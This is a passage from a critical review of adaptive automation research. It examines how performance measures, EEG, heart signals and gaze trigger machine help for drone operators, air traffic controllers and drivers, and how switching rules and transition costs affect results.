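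De Visser and Parasuraman (2011) based their trigger on the number of robotic vehicles a participant had to control. Participants again did a reconnaissance task, this time in a detailed simulation of air and ground vehicles, with help from an automatic target recogniser. The first experiment varied the recogniser's reliability. According to the abstract in ScienceGate's online index of research papers, *adaptive aiding*, human and recogniser together did better than either alone. The second experiment compared no recogniser, a static one, and one that came on only when the load was high.

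O'Hara and Higgins report that adaptive help did not improve target detection. But participants who had it showed better situation awareness, more self-confidence and a lower workload than in the other conditions, and they trusted the automation slightly more. All but one of these benefits are normally self-reported, so they are stronger evidence that people liked working this way than that the mission went better.

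The lower workload with adaptive help than with static help also needs an explanation. Both conditions provided the recogniser when the load was high, but when it was low, participants in the adaptive condition had less help and more to do. One possibility is that monitoring an imperfect recogniser may take more effort in easy periods than the recogniser saves. Another is that people notice help more when it arrives as things get difficult than when it was there all along, and may rate it more generously.

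### Performance in the drone experiment

*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes adaptive automation as supporting people only when their performance is in jeopardy. A performance trigger does not quite fit this description, because it detects a drop in performance only after the operator has missed something.

The drone study that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2009 is the most frequently described example. In its baseline experiment, 16 young adults each ran eight five-minute missions without automation. They were bad at noticing when an icon moved on the situation map, detecting 35 percent of the moves that happened while they were identifying drone targets and only 13 percent of those that coincided with a flashing status bar for the ground vehicle. Detection during target identification fell from 42 percent with ten drone targets to 28 percent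 with 20, which suggested that the score was sensitive enough to trigger automation.

Another 16 people, aged 18 to 28, took part in the main experiment. Each ran 12 missions, four in each of the manual, static and adaptive conditions. Every mission had 20 drone targets, seven stops by the ground vehicle, and eight icon moves. The researchers varied task load through the radio messages. In the easy version, 16 of the 20 call signs were the participant's own, so a key press was usually right. In the hard version only four were, so the participant had to listen more carefully.

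After the fourth icon move, about two and a half minutes into the mission, the software compared the participant's score with a threshold of 50 percent. In the adaptive condition, the target recogniser came on if the score was below the threshold. It then stayed on until the end, because there was no threshold for switching it off. The software did not check the score again. The term "static" is somewhat misleading, because the recogniser was also off for the first half of the mission in that condition. It came on at the same point for everybody, whatever their score. A spoken and written message announced that it had come on.

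Results for the second half of the mission were as follows, except that the workload rating covers the whole mission:

| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes detected (%) | 22.6 | 42.9 | 57.8 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly (%) | 29.7 | 58.2 | 65.6 |
| Reaction time to own call sign (seconds) | 1.51 | 1.48 | 1.27 |
| Rated workload (0–100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

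All the differences in the table were significant except those between manual and static on reaction time and between static and adaptive on the awareness questions. Each half of a mission had only two awareness questions, so the test may have been too coarse to show a difference. The recogniser had no effect on how people handled the ground vehicle.

The paper reports a 54 percent improvement in change detection from static to adaptive automation in one place and a 34 percent improvement in another. The percentages in the table give a relative improvement of about 35 percent, or 15 percentage points. Each mission had four icon moves in its second half, so this is 0.6 more detected moves per mission.

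Parasuraman and colleagues' own account of who got help makes it hard to believe their explanation for this advantage, which is that help arrived when the individual needed it. The recogniser came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions and in all 64 static ones. In the hard missions, every participant scored below the threshold, so the recogniser came on for everyone in the adaptive condition, at the same time as in the static condition. In the easy missions, it stayed off for three people the first time and for one the second time. The statistical results were the same when the researchers left out the participants who had gone without help.

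The adaptive condition therefore did better even among people who, as far as the paper describes, received the same help at the same moment, so matching the help to each person's performance cannot explain the difference. Scores before the recogniser came on did not differ between conditions, which makes it less likely that people were simply trying harder in the adaptive missions. The remaining explanations are chance or a difference between the conditions that the paper does not mention. The experiment is good evidence that a target recogniser helps a person supervising two vehicles, but poor evidence that a performance trigger makes the recogniser more helpful.

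The two conditions produced such similar results because the threshold was too high. In the baseline experiment, average detection ranged from 9 to 44 percent across conditions. The 50 percent threshold was above all of these averages, and the researchers expected many participants to fall below it. A lower threshold would have divided participants more evenly and tested the idea properly.

The paper also claims that adaptive help levels out differences between people. In the first run of easy missions, the three participants who got no help had been better at noticing changes in the first half than the 13 who got it, and in the second half the two groups were about equal. But people who score unusually well or badly on four chances will tend to score closer to average on the next four, with or without help. With only three people in one group, the lack of a significant difference in the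 second half is also weak evidence that the groups had become equal.

### Late, noisy and ambiguous

Four icon moves are too few to judge reliably whether a participant needs help. If each move is an independent chance, a participant who notices 60 percent of moves in the long run will still notice fewer than two out of four in 18 percent of missions, and get help they don't need. Someone with a long-run rate of 40 percent will notice at least two in 52 percent of missions, and go without help they should have had. Waiting for more icon moves would make the score more reliable, but the mission would be nearly over before the help arrived. Any rule that relies on occasional responses has to trade accuracy against delay.

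A continuous measure eases the problem. In a study that O'Hara and Higgins review, Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2012) used the position of a simulated car in its lane, which a computer can read many times a second. When experienced drivers drifted, the adaptive system gave an alert, then a warning if they did nothing. They kept closer to the centre of the lane than with a non-adaptive system that displayed their position all the time. However, as O'Hara and Higgins point out, an alert attracts attention in a way that a display does not, so the alert might have worked as well on another schedule.

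A low score also doesn't show what is wrong. Miller notes that performance depends on skill, effort and time pressure as well as on how demanding the task is. A beginner who needs practice may get the same score in a quiet period as an expert who needs relief in a crisis. According to the Navy report, pilots may also achieve a good score by neglecting less critical tasks. A trigger that measures only the task they protect will miss this neglect.

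### Combining scores from several tasks

One response to the last problem is to measure everything the operator does. Gloria Calhoun's group at the US Air Force Research Laboratory did this in a series of simulator experiments in which one person supervised several drones. The operator's performance on five kinds of task determined how much the computer helped with one of them, image analysis.

In the first experiment (Calhoun, Ward and Ruff, 2011), image analysis was better with adaptive than with static automation. Miller reports that performance improved on all types of task, but according to O'Hara and Higgins some of the improvements were not statistically significant. Participants rated their workload lower and their awareness higher in the adaptive condition. Under this rule, however, participants seldom did well enough to lower the level of automation, so it tended to stay high, where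 complacency is a greater risk.

Calhoun, Ruff and colleagues (2012) therefore made the automation level easier to lower and left the requirement for raising it unchanged. This kept the automation at a lower level, and participants were still faster and more accurate at image analysis than with static automation. The differences in rated workload and awareness were not significant this time, nor was a difference in trust that favoured static automation. The two versions of the rule produced quite different amounts of automation, so it is risky to generalise about performance triggers from a single set of thresholds.

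The scoring had another weakness. Many participants admitted that they ignored the image task because it was hard, although it was the only task the computer could have helped with. They concentrated instead on simple, frequent tasks that often took one click. Because they scored well on those, the rule classed them as coping and kept the level of automation low.

Miller's thesis tested giving important tasks more weight in the score as a remedy. The 32 participants, 26 of them military employees, were in two groups. Each person supervised three drones in three 15-minute trials. They had 20 seconds to count the green diamonds among other shapes in each image. At the low level of automation, they chose from eight possible counts. At the medium level, the computer highlighted one of the eight. At the high level, it showed only its recommendation, which they could accept or reject, and accepted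 it for them if they did nothing. The recommendation was wrong for six of the 30 images in each trial, so anyone who stopped checking at the higher levels risked giving wrong counts.

The rule worked in three steps. The computer first compared the time each response took with an expected range, and recorded *d* = −1 if the response was faster, 0 if it was within the range, and +1 if it was slower. It then multiplied *d* by the weight of the task, *w*. Finally it added the result to a running total:

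*S* → *S* + *wd*

When *S* reached an upper limit, the level of automation rose by one step, and when it fell to zero, the level dropped by one. After each change *S* went back to its starting value. For one group every weight was 1. For the other group, Miller calculated the weight from the task's priority in percent, *p*, and the number of times it occurred in a trial, *f*, as *w* = 2*p*/*f*, dropping any fraction:

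| Task | Expected time (seconds) | Priority (%) | Times per trial | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking on a red aircraft that appears on the map | 6–9 | 45 | 17 | 5 |
| Planning: assigning targets to drones | 6–9 | 30, with rerouting | 10, with rerouting | 6 |
| Planning: rerouting the drones | 33–36 | 30, with assigning | 10, with assigning | 6 |
| Analysing an image | 10–13 | 15 | 30 | 1 |
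| Clicking on a warning light | 8–11 | 10 | 17 | 1 |

Dividing by *f* keeps a task from dominating the score just because it is frequent. With equal weights, images could account for 41 percent of the points in a trial and red aircraft for 23 percent. With Miller's weights, images account for 16 percent and red aircraft for 44 percent, which is close to their stated priorities.

The weights also made the level change much more abruptly. In the weighted version, *S* started at 4 and the upper limit was 8. A single slow response to a red aircraft added 5, which was enough to raise the level, and a single fast one lowered it. Four slow responses to images also raised the level. In the unweighted version, *S* started at 2 with an upper limit of 5, so it took three slow responses of any kind to raise the level and two fast ones to lower it. In Miller's worked example, after the same eight responses,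 most of them slow, the weighted rule has reached the high level and the unweighted rule has only just reached the medium one.

Performance did not differ significantly between the two groups. Participants with the weighted rule were significantly less surprised by the automation's actions, and tended to feel that changes in level matched how well they were doing. Miller, Miller and Calhoun (2014), which appears to report the same experiment, also found that participants considered the weighted changes less disruptive, according to O'Hara and Higgins. This may be because operators know when they have just been slow with a high-priority task, so they understand a change that follows at once, whereas the reason for a change is harder to see when it follows the third slow click on a warning light.

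Since neither group had static automation or worked entirely by hand, the experiment can't show whether either rule was better than those alternatives. Both rules also used the same expected times for everyone. Miller took these from averages in earlier pilot studies and allowed a margin of 1.5 seconds on either side. A naturally slow operator would therefore get help even when not under pressure, and a fast one would lose it even under great strain. The air traffic experiment by Kaber and colleagues avoided this by setting thresholds from each student's own scores in training.

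Participants told Miller that they would prefer changes based on workload. The thesis ends by recommending a hybrid, in which the computer adds up the operator's current tasks, weighted by priority, and helps when the total exceeds a threshold set for that operator. This would correct the two worst faults of a load trigger, which are that it treats all tasks as equally important and ignores differences between operators. It could also act before performance dropped.

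The personal threshold could be based on an operator's baseline performance and working memory capacity, both of which are easy to measure before a shift. In a study reviewed by O'Hara and Higgins, Saqer and colleagues (2011) tested students on a simulated air defence task. The students' performance on a baseline test predicted how well they later did with automated help. Working memory capacity did not predict performance, but students with more of it made better use of the help. A threshold based on these measures would not change as the operator grew tired during the shift.

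## Switching on signals from the operator's brain, heart and eyes

A performance trigger has little data to use when the operator is only monitoring, whereas the brain, heart and eyes produce signals all the time. Byrne and Parasuraman recognized this advantage in 1996 but expected the technology to need years of further work. In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (2016), Aricò, Borghini and colleagues argued that progress in brain–computer interfaces had made the idea feasible.

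### From a voltage on the scalp to a switch

Their system for air traffic controllers works in six steps:

1. Nine electrodes on the controller's head record an electroencephalogram (EEG), the faint electrical activity of the brain, 256 times a second.
2. Software filters out frequencies below 1 and above 30 hertz, and uses the signal from a forehead electrode to subtract blinks. It cuts the recording into overlapping two-second pieces and discards any with a voltage beyond 100 microvolts, a steep drift or a sudden jump, which probably come from movement.
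3. For each remaining piece, the software calculates the power in two frequency bands: theta (roughly 4 to 8 hertz) at the front of the head and alpha (roughly 8 to 13 hertz) further back. Theta usually rises and alpha falls as a task gets harder. The exact bands depend on where the person's own alpha activity peaks.
4. Before the real task, the controller handles three minutes of easy traffic and three of hard traffic. A classifier selects the features that best separate the two recordings and gives each a weight.
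5. During the task, the software combines the features *f*<sub>i</sub> with their weights *w*<sub>i</sub> and a constant *b*, and averages the result over the last 30 seconds to estimate workload:

   *y*(*t*) = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>*f*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) + *b*

6. Help comes on when the average is above a threshold and goes off when it is below. The software sets this threshold for each person from the calibration data, so as to catch most of the hard traffic with few false alarms.

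On the calibration data, the classifier distinguished hard traffic from easy with an average accuracy of 75 percent, where guessing would give 50. That figure is for single two-second pieces, so the 30-second average should be more accurate. But each piece starts an eighth of a second after the one before, so neighbouring pieces share 94 percent of their data. If the researchers trained the classifier on some pieces and tested it on their neighbours, the 75 percent figure is too high. They do not report how they divided the pieces between training and testing.

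Averaging also delays the switch. If easy traffic scores 0 and hard traffic scores 1, the average would take about 14 seconds to pass the mean threshold of 0.48 after an instant jump from 0 to 1. That is far too slow for an emergency that lasts seconds, but acceptable for traffic that builds up over minutes.

Heart signals go through much the same steps, with features such as variation in the time between beats. Gaze needs fewer steps because an eye tracker directly measures where the person is looking.

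### The engagement index

The best-known EEG trigger needs no classifier. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, compared several formulas for how engaged a person is in a task, and this one did best:

*E* = β / (α + θ)

The letters stand for power in the beta, alpha and theta bands. Beta activity is faster than alpha, at 13 to 22 hertz in later work with the same index. Beta activity tends to increase with arousal, while alpha and theta tend to increase as people become less alert.

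Pope and colleagues had no independent measure of engagement to check the formulas against, so they let each index control the task and observed how often it switched between manual and automatic control. Under negative feedback, the machine takes over when the index rises and hands the task back when it falls. If steering by hand raises the index and watching lowers it, each switch soon causes the next, so control alternates in short stretches. Positive feedback reverses the rule. A rising index keeps the person steering, which raises it further, so the stretches are longer and less regular. An index unrelated to engagement should behave much the same under both rules.

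Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, reported that only six people had taken part in the earlier test and repeated it with 36 students. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred whenever the task was in manual mode. Twelve students had *E* as their index, twelve had β/α and twelve had 1/α. The computer updated the index every two seconds and switched modes according to whether it was rising or falling, not its level. Each student completed three 16-minute trials, with the two kinds of feedback alternating every four minutes.

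With *E*, the task switched more often under negative feedback in all three trials. The other two indices showed no consistent pattern. Tracking was slightly better under negative feedback, with an average error of 11.07 against 12.03, though technical problems left performance data for only 18 students. Negative feedback was compared only with its exact opposite, so the results do not show that either rule is better than a fixed division of work.

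Freeman also compared brain activity in manual and automatic periods, but much of that comparison is circular. Under negative feedback the computer used automatic mode when the index was rising, so students with *E* would be expected to have more beta activity in automatic periods, as they did. The number of switches is better evidence because it depends on how the student responds after each one. But it can't separate mental engagement from other things that change when someone takes hold of a joystick, such as hand and eye movements.

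*A Bio-Cybernetic System for Adaptive Automation* reports another test of the same ratio, in which people did either one task or several at once. According to its abstract, the system was sensitive to the increase in task load.

### Help timed by someone else's brain

None of these tests shows that the signal has to come from the operator who gets the help. O'Hara and Higgins describe a yoked-control tracking experiment that addresses this. They credit it to Sebok, but it appears to be the one that Prinzel, Freeman, Scerbo and colleagues published in *Human Factors* in 2003. In one group, each person's own engagement index switched the tracking task between manual and automatic. For a second group, the task switched on the schedules of people in the first, and for a third it switched at random. The first group tracked better and had a lower workload.

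This is stronger evidence for a physiological trigger than any comparison with unaided work. But the task kept switching in all three groups, so the first group may have done better partly because badly timed switches harmed performance in the other two. Keeping a target centred is also very different from managing a cockpit.

Wilson and Russell (2007) used a more realistic task, in which operators controlled several simulated drones. An artificial neural network learned to recognise high workload from physiological signals, and the operator got help when the network detected it. Performance improved by about 50 percent compared with no help. The benefit was significantly smaller when the help came at random times. Help was more effective when the researchers set the difficulty level that triggered it for each operator individually than when they used the group's average.

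Ting and colleagues (2010) tested a simulated cabin air system that also switched automation in response to the operator's heart and brain signals. Because they compared it with a non-adaptive system, the better performance they found may have come from when the automation changed, how much automation there was, or the fact that it changed at all.

### Less on the screen for busy controllers

To test their system, Aricò and colleagues recruited twelve students who were finishing three years of training at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. Each handled two 15-minute scenarios on a realistic simulator. Traffic was light for the first five minutes, increased over the next five, and was heavy for the last five. In one scenario the workload estimate controlled the radar display, and in the other the computer calculated the estimate but did nothing with it. When the estimate was high,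 the display changed in four ways:

- It showed only critical alerts.
- The label of the aircraft speaking on the radio turned blue until the controller pointed at it.
- Collision warnings appeared as a box shrinking around the label, instead of a blinking colour.
- Aircraft that would not cross the controller's sector disappeared.

Only the filtering of alerts and aircraft takes any work off the controller. The other two changes affect how the display presents information.

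Help came on more often in heavy traffic than in light traffic (p = 0.04), as intended. The workload estimate was lower with help than without in heavy traffic (p = 0.04) but did not differ in light traffic. Controllers also responded faster with help, averaged across seven actions such as handing an aircraft to the next sector (p = 0.045). Their own workload ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.068), although the paper's discussion treats them as confirmation.

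The lower workload estimate is weak evidence, because the same measure was used both to trigger the help and to judge its success. Removing aircraft and blinking labels from a screen changes where people look, which could affect the EEG whether or not they feel less strain. The faster responses are more convincing, but they may show only that the altered display was better. The paper describes the ordinary collision warning as an inefficient way to catch a controller's attention. If so, there is little reason to save the altered display for moments of high workload, and a group that had it throughout might have done just as well.

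Earlier evidence from realistic settings is thin. Aricò and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Abbass and colleagues that combined EEG with measures of traffic. Four controllers worked with the system for 50 minutes and rated their own performance higher when the adaptation was on, but the difference was not significant. Aricò and colleagues also list Berka, Levendowski and colleagues (2005), *Evaluation of an EEG-workload model in the Aegis simulation environment*, among the studies in which automation reduced workload. However, its abstract describes the work, which involved five people in a simulated naval command centre, only as a first step towards a closed loop.

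### More work for idle controllers

Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, used similar technology for the opposite problem. They simulated a future in which a computer sequences arrivals and resolves conflicts while the controller mostly watches. The system returned work to the controller when the controller's vigilance dropped.

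Fourteen professional Italian controllers, with an average age of 45, each completed two 45-minute scenarios based on traffic at Munich airport. In one, automation stayed at the high level throughout. In the other, a computer reviewed the controller's EEG every five minutes. If vigilance had mostly been low, the computer switched to a level where the controller had to accept each aircraft and deal with conflicts by hand. This level also covered a larger sector, highlighted neglected aircraft and included questions about the traffic. If vigilance had mostly been high, the computer restored full automation.

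| Measure | Constant high automation | Adaptive automation |
|---|---|---|
| Average vigilance score (0 = low, 1 = high) | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Time with low vigilance (%) | 60 | 39 |
| Drop in vigilance from first to last five minutes (%) | 49.9 | 21.4 |
| Eye fixations per second | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Overall workload rating | 38 | 43 |

The differences in vigilance score, time with low vigilance and fixations were significant, but the difference in workload ratings was not. The researchers did not test the drop over time. Controllers also looked at new aircraft slightly sooner in the adaptive scenario (p = 0.045). Scores on a questionnaire about wandering thoughts did not differ significantly.

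The eye data are hard to interpret. More fixations per second could mean that controllers were monitoring the screen more actively, which would favour constant automation. Di Flumeri and colleagues prefer to interpret fewer, longer fixations as a sign of more careful processing. This is possible, but it is then hard to say what result would have counted against the system.

Calibration is a bigger concern. Each controller first watched highly automated traffic for 15 minutes. The researchers trained the classifier to treat the first five minutes, when they asked the controller two questions, as high vigilance and the last five as low. Anything else that changed over the 15 minutes, such as posture or the contact between electrodes and skin, could have influenced the classifier's weights. The controllers also only watched during calibration, so when they later had to click and issue instructions,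 a higher score may partly have reflected that activity.

According to the abstract, performance measures confirmed the results, but the paper explains that performance could not be measured because full automation required no actions from the controllers. The study therefore can't show that the controllers would have handled a failure better. Four of the paper's ten authors worked for BrainSigns, a company in this field.

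Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include a scenario with randomly timed switches. They expect random switching would also have slowed the loss of vigilance, but less effectively. Decisions came once every five minutes, so each scenario had at most eight chances to switch. A timer that gave controllers some work every ten minutes might have achieved much of the same effect without electrodes.

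### When the driver looks away

A driver looking at a radio can't see the road, so a gaze trigger doesn't require a theory of how brain activity relates to workload. Designers still have to decide whether the car should start steering for a distracted driver or stop steering to make the driver pay attention. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018) tested both approaches in *Adaptive automation: automatically (dis)engaging automation during visually distracted driving*.

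Their 31 participants drove a simulated car along an empty road at a constant 70 km/h, steering with a wheel in front of a desktop monitor. Six times in each drive, a beep told them to change the CD in a player beside them. They drove under three conditions:

- Manual: they always steered themselves.
- Backup: they steered until they had looked away from the monitor for 1.5 seconds. The car then steered until they had looked back for a total of 4.5 seconds.
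- Forced manual: the car steered until they had looked away for 1.5 seconds. They then had to steer until they had looked back for 4.5 seconds.

The second rule may seem perverse, but Cabrall and colleagues point out that carmakers were already moving in that direction. Many 2017 models with partial automation handed control back to drivers who did not supervise it properly. The medians were:

| Measure | Manual | Backup | Forced manual |
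|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from lane centre (m) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Average distance while steering by hand (m) | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Largest distance from lane centre (m) | 2.49 | 1.67 | 3.14 |
| Score on the CD task (0–10) | 8.50 | 9.00 | 8.67 |
| Rated workload (0–100) | 46.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |

Forced manual control gave the best average position only because the car steered for 76 percent of the drive, compared with 22 percent in the backup condition. Safety depends more on the largest error. The lane was five metres wide, so an error of 3.14 metres put the middle of the car well outside it. That error was significantly larger than with backup, though not significantly larger than in manual driving by the researchers' strict standard. Part of the problem was that the physical wheel did not turn while the car was steering, so the car could swerve when the driver took over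 with the wheel off-centre.

Of the 31 drivers, 22 chose backup as their favourite, eight chose manual driving and one chose forced manual. Drivers also looked away more with backup. This was harmless in the study because the automated steering never failed, but on a real road a system that rewards drivers for looking away could increase the distraction it is meant to protect against.

The experiment favours backup over the other two conditions, but not over static automation. The car stayed almost exactly in the centre of the lane whenever it steered itself, so leaving the automation on throughout would have produced smaller errors than any of the three conditions. Adaptive steering is therefore justified only if it helps when the automation is unreliable or keeps drivers in practice, and the experiment did not test either possibility.

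Even this simple trigger made mistakes. The tracker sometimes lost track of a driver's eyes, and the software treated the missing data as looking away. That error gives an attentive driver unneeded help in the backup condition and turns off the steering in the forced condition. Some drivers also glanced back and forth so quickly that they never looked away for a full 1.5 seconds, so they never triggered a switch.

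### One signal, several meanings

EEG and heart signals are much harder to interpret than gaze. For example, Aricò and colleagues describe a rise in theta power as a sign that the task is getting harder, but in the engagement index more theta lowers the score, which counts as disengagement. Di Flumeri and colleagues also associate rising theta and alpha with falling vigilance. An overloaded operator with high theta could therefore look disengaged, and a negative-feedback rule would then give the operator more work. This need not happen, because alpha usually falls under load, which raises the index, and because the systems use different parts of the scalp. But a designer can't assume that one formula will detect both overload and boredom.

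Calibration partly solves this, since the classifier learns from each person's own data whether more theta means more or less workload. But the classifier has only two categories, easy and hard traffic, so a controller who is frightened, annoyed or unwell still gets a score somewhere between them. Heart rate variability is similarly ambiguous, since a high value can mean either relief or inattention, as the driving aid in Taylor and colleagues' experiment showed.

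Combining several sources may help resolve the ambiguity. In *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Rauffet (2021) classifies workload from physiological signals and the operator's behaviour together. If an operator's heart signals suggest strain while their responses slow down, overload is more likely than excitement.

Movement is another obstacle. Air traffic controllers talk, turn their heads and reach for things, which produces voltages larger than the brain's. Both air traffic systems discard contaminated pieces of the recording, but neither paper reports the proportion lost. People probably move and talk most when they are busiest, so the systems may have less usable data at those times, when the estimate is most important.

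People differ enough that both groups of researchers calibrated their systems for each controller, and Wilson and Russell's results suggest that this is worthwhile. But both groups calibrated shortly before the test, so the experiments don't show how well a calibration made in the morning would work at the end of a shift or the next day.

Fatigue could change both the signal and the effect of acting on it. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022) reviews experiments in which people alternated between simple tasks for one to three hours. In most of them, switching tasks added more time or errors as people got tired. A system that responds to fatigue by handing over a function would then make operators switch tasks when they find it hardest. In some of the experiments, a cue or time to prepare reduced the added time or errors, which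 supports announcing the switch.

The kind of help an operator needs may also depend on how tired they are. Hinss and colleagues describe a study by Dorrian and colleagues in which professional train drivers worked simulated eight-hour shifts. The drivers did things they should not have when moderately tired, such as braking more than necessary, but mostly failed to act when needed once they were extremely tired. A sensor that detects only fatigue would not show which kind of error to guard against.

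### Predicting mistakes instead of strain

Mistakes are what matter in the end, so a classifier could try to predict them directly. Zhou and Liao (2022), in *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support*, propose this for people who watch construction sites on camera. Automatic hazard alarms usually have a low threshold so that they miss little, but people can learn to ignore alarms that are often false. The proposed system would use a low threshold only when the person's brain activity suggested that they were likely to overlook a hazard.

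Researchers recorded the EEG of 70 construction workers who judged whether 120 photographs of building sites were safe or hazardous. Average accuracy ranged from 59 percent for unstable structures to 66 percent for electrical hazards. The researchers divided the workers into high, medium and low performers, then trained an image-recognition network to identify a worker's group from the EEG. The network was right about 70 percent of the time for electrical hazards and missing edge protection, and 66 percent for unstable structures. The researchers compare this with 33 percent for guessing among three groups, but if the groups were unequal, always naming the largest would be right more often.

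These results give little support to the proposed alarm. The study grouped workers by overall accuracy, so each worker had the same label for every photograph. The network therefore learned at most to distinguish good performers from poor ones, not to detect when a particular worker was about to make a mistake. Zhou and Liao used 80 percent of the data for training and 20 percent for testing, but do not say whether they kept each worker's recordings in the same set. If the same people appeared in both sets, the network could have scored well by recognising individual workers' brain signals. No one used the alarm in the experiment, so its effect on missed hazards and false alarms is unknown.

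### Estimating awareness and trust

A system could in principle respond to a loss of situation awareness instead of a change in workload, and eye tracking makes this partly possible. In Di Flumeri and colleagues' simulator, the low-automation level highlighted any aircraft that the controller had not looked at in the time it took to fly 1.5 nautical miles, which is about 22 seconds at 250 knots. A controller who has not looked at an aircraft for that long probably has a gap in perception, the first part of Endsley's definition of situation awareness. Eye tracking can miss other losses of awareness, because a controller can look straight at two aircraft without realising that they will collide.

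Trust poses a different difficulty because it has no single right level. Hinss and colleagues use Lee and See's definition, in which trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is. A high trust measurement is therefore useful only alongside an estimate of the automation's reliability. Their example is a passenger ship that ran aground after its crew had relied on automatic navigation for more than a day. The crew's confidence would have been reasonable if the ship had been on course, and a sensor on the crew could not have detected that it was off course.

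## When to switch, and for how long

Designers need a rule for deciding when a trigger's readings should cause a switch. In *Designing adaptive systems*, Rusnock and Geiger (2016) point out that earlier researchers had studied what to automate, how, and how much, but had done little work on when. Timing matters because every reading contains some noise and every switch may disturb the operator.

### Eight readings and three rules

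The following example is invented for illustration. A system scores workload from 0 to 100 every five seconds, and help is off at the start. The readings are 58, 61, 59, 62, 58, 63, 59 and 61. Three rules treat them very differently:

- **One threshold.** Help is on whenever the reading is above 60. This causes seven switches in eight readings.
- **Separate invoking and revoking thresholds.** Help comes on above 60 and goes off only below 50. This causes one switch, at the second reading.
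- **Persistence.** Help comes on only after three successive readings above 60. This causes no switches.

With a single threshold, the system turns help on or off at the next reading after workload crosses it. With separate thresholds, help starts just as quickly but ends later. If workload settles between the two, at 55 for example, the operator keeps the help indefinitely, even though a workload of 55 would never have triggered it. This is a drawback in a system that is also supposed to prevent inattention.

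The persistence rule starts help later. If workload jumps to 70 and stays there, help arrives ten seconds later than under the other two rules. The delay is much longer when workload hovers around the threshold. If each reading independently has a 50 percent chance of being above 60, getting three in a row takes 14 readings on average, or 70 seconds. In return, the rule filters out noise. If an operator is coping well but 10 percent of readings are above 60 by chance, a single threshold gives a false alarm after 50 seconds on average, and the persistence rule after about an hour and a half.

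However, real readings are rarely independent. The system in *SAHRTA* (Heard, Fortune and Adams, 2020) estimates workload every five seconds from the last 30 seconds of data on heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Successive estimates therefore share 25 seconds of data, and one burst of noise can easily affect three of them.

Heard and colleagues' system combines persistence with separate thresholds. It predicts the operator's performance one minute ahead on a scale from 0 to 1. It automates every task the operator is not working on if predicted performance falls below 0.70, or if the last three workload estimates all indicate overload. It returns the tasks if predicted performance rises above 0.85, or if the last three estimates all indicate underload. They chose three estimates to keep the automation from turning on and off with every new one. As described in the paper, however, the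 rules can conflict, because an underloaded operator whose predicted performance is below 0.70 meets the conditions for switching the automation both on and off.

In a pilot study, 18 people walked between four screens to do the tasks of a simulated drone operator. Overall performance was better with the adaptive system than without it. But ten people had no adaptation and the other eight were split among three versions of the system, so the study provides little evidence about the switching rule itself.

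Montgomery tests persistence more directly in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*. One version of the rule reallocated a task as soon as performance crossed a threshold, and the other required performance to keep changing beyond it. People performed better under the second version without relying heavily on automation, and they appeared to make fewer errors about which mode the system was in, but they did slightly worse on a secondary task.

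### What a switch has to earn

A switch pays only if the help lasts long enough to make up for the disturbance. Let *b* be the number of errors that the help prevents per second, *t* the time it stays on, and *c* the number of errors that the transition causes. The switch is worthwhile if:

*bt* > *c*

If automation prevents 0.02 errors per second and switching to it causes 0.5 errors, it must stay on for more than 0.5 / 0.02 = 25 seconds to prevent more errors than the switch causes. If handing the task back causes another 0.5 errors, it must stay on for more than 50 seconds.

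With the same invented numbers, the three rules can be compared over the 40 seconds that the eight readings cover:

| Rule | Switches | Time with help (seconds) | Errors prevented | Errors caused by switching | Net change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 7 | 20 | 0.4 | 3.5 | +3.1 |
| Separate thresholds | 1 | 35 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Three in a row | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The single threshold does far more harm than good here, even though the help is useful whenever it is on. Separate thresholds do slightly more good than harm, but that result does not yet include the harm from returning the task to the operator.

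A peak in workload must last even longer to justify a switch if the help starts late. If the peak lasts *D* seconds and help arrives *d* seconds after it begins, the help is useful for only *D* − *d* seconds. With a ten-second delay, a peak would have to last more than 35 seconds to justify even the first switch.

### Evidence that transitions cost something

The inequality is useful only if transitions themselves impair performance. Di Nocera (2007), in *Cognitive Aspects and Behavioral Effects of Transitions Between Levels of Automation*, expected them to do so whether the level of automation rose or fell. On this view, each level calls for its own way of working, and people need time to switch, even when the new level makes the task easier.

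Twenty people played Tetris at three speeds while counting high-pitched tones. In the automated version, a grey "ghost" block showed where the falling block would land. In the manual version, players had to work this out themselves. The game switched versions after one or three minutes. Performance was the proportion of lines completed, and it was compared with performance in sequences without a switch.

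Gaining the ghost block improved performance at the highest speed but worsened it at the lowest. The advantage also disappeared if players had spent three minutes, rather than one, in the manual version. Di Nocera concludes that shifts towards automation, like shifts away from it, can disrupt performance.

Di Nocera also measured how widely players' fixations were scattered over the screen. In these experiments, the scatter increased with workload. It fell significantly when players gained the ghost block and rose when they lost it, but the rise was not significant (p = 0.13). Gaining the block therefore seems to have reduced workload overall, even though it hurt performance in the easy game.

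The experiment does not isolate the disruption caused by a transition. That would require comparing the minute after players gained the ghost block with a minute when they had been using it all along. It is unclear from the report whether the baseline was unbroken automation, unbroken manual play or a mixture of the two. If it included manual play, the results combine the benefit of the ghost block with the disruption of getting used to it. This could explain the effect of speed. When blocks fall quickly, the benefit of knowing where they will land outweighs the disruption, but when they fall slowly it may not.

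In *Adaptive Automation As A Task Switching And Task Congruence Challenge*, Reinerman-Jones, Taylor and colleagues (2011) tested how turning automation on and off affects performance. Switching harmed performance when demand was high but improved it when demand was low, which is nearly the opposite of the Tetris result. Switching during a quiet period may help keep operators alert.

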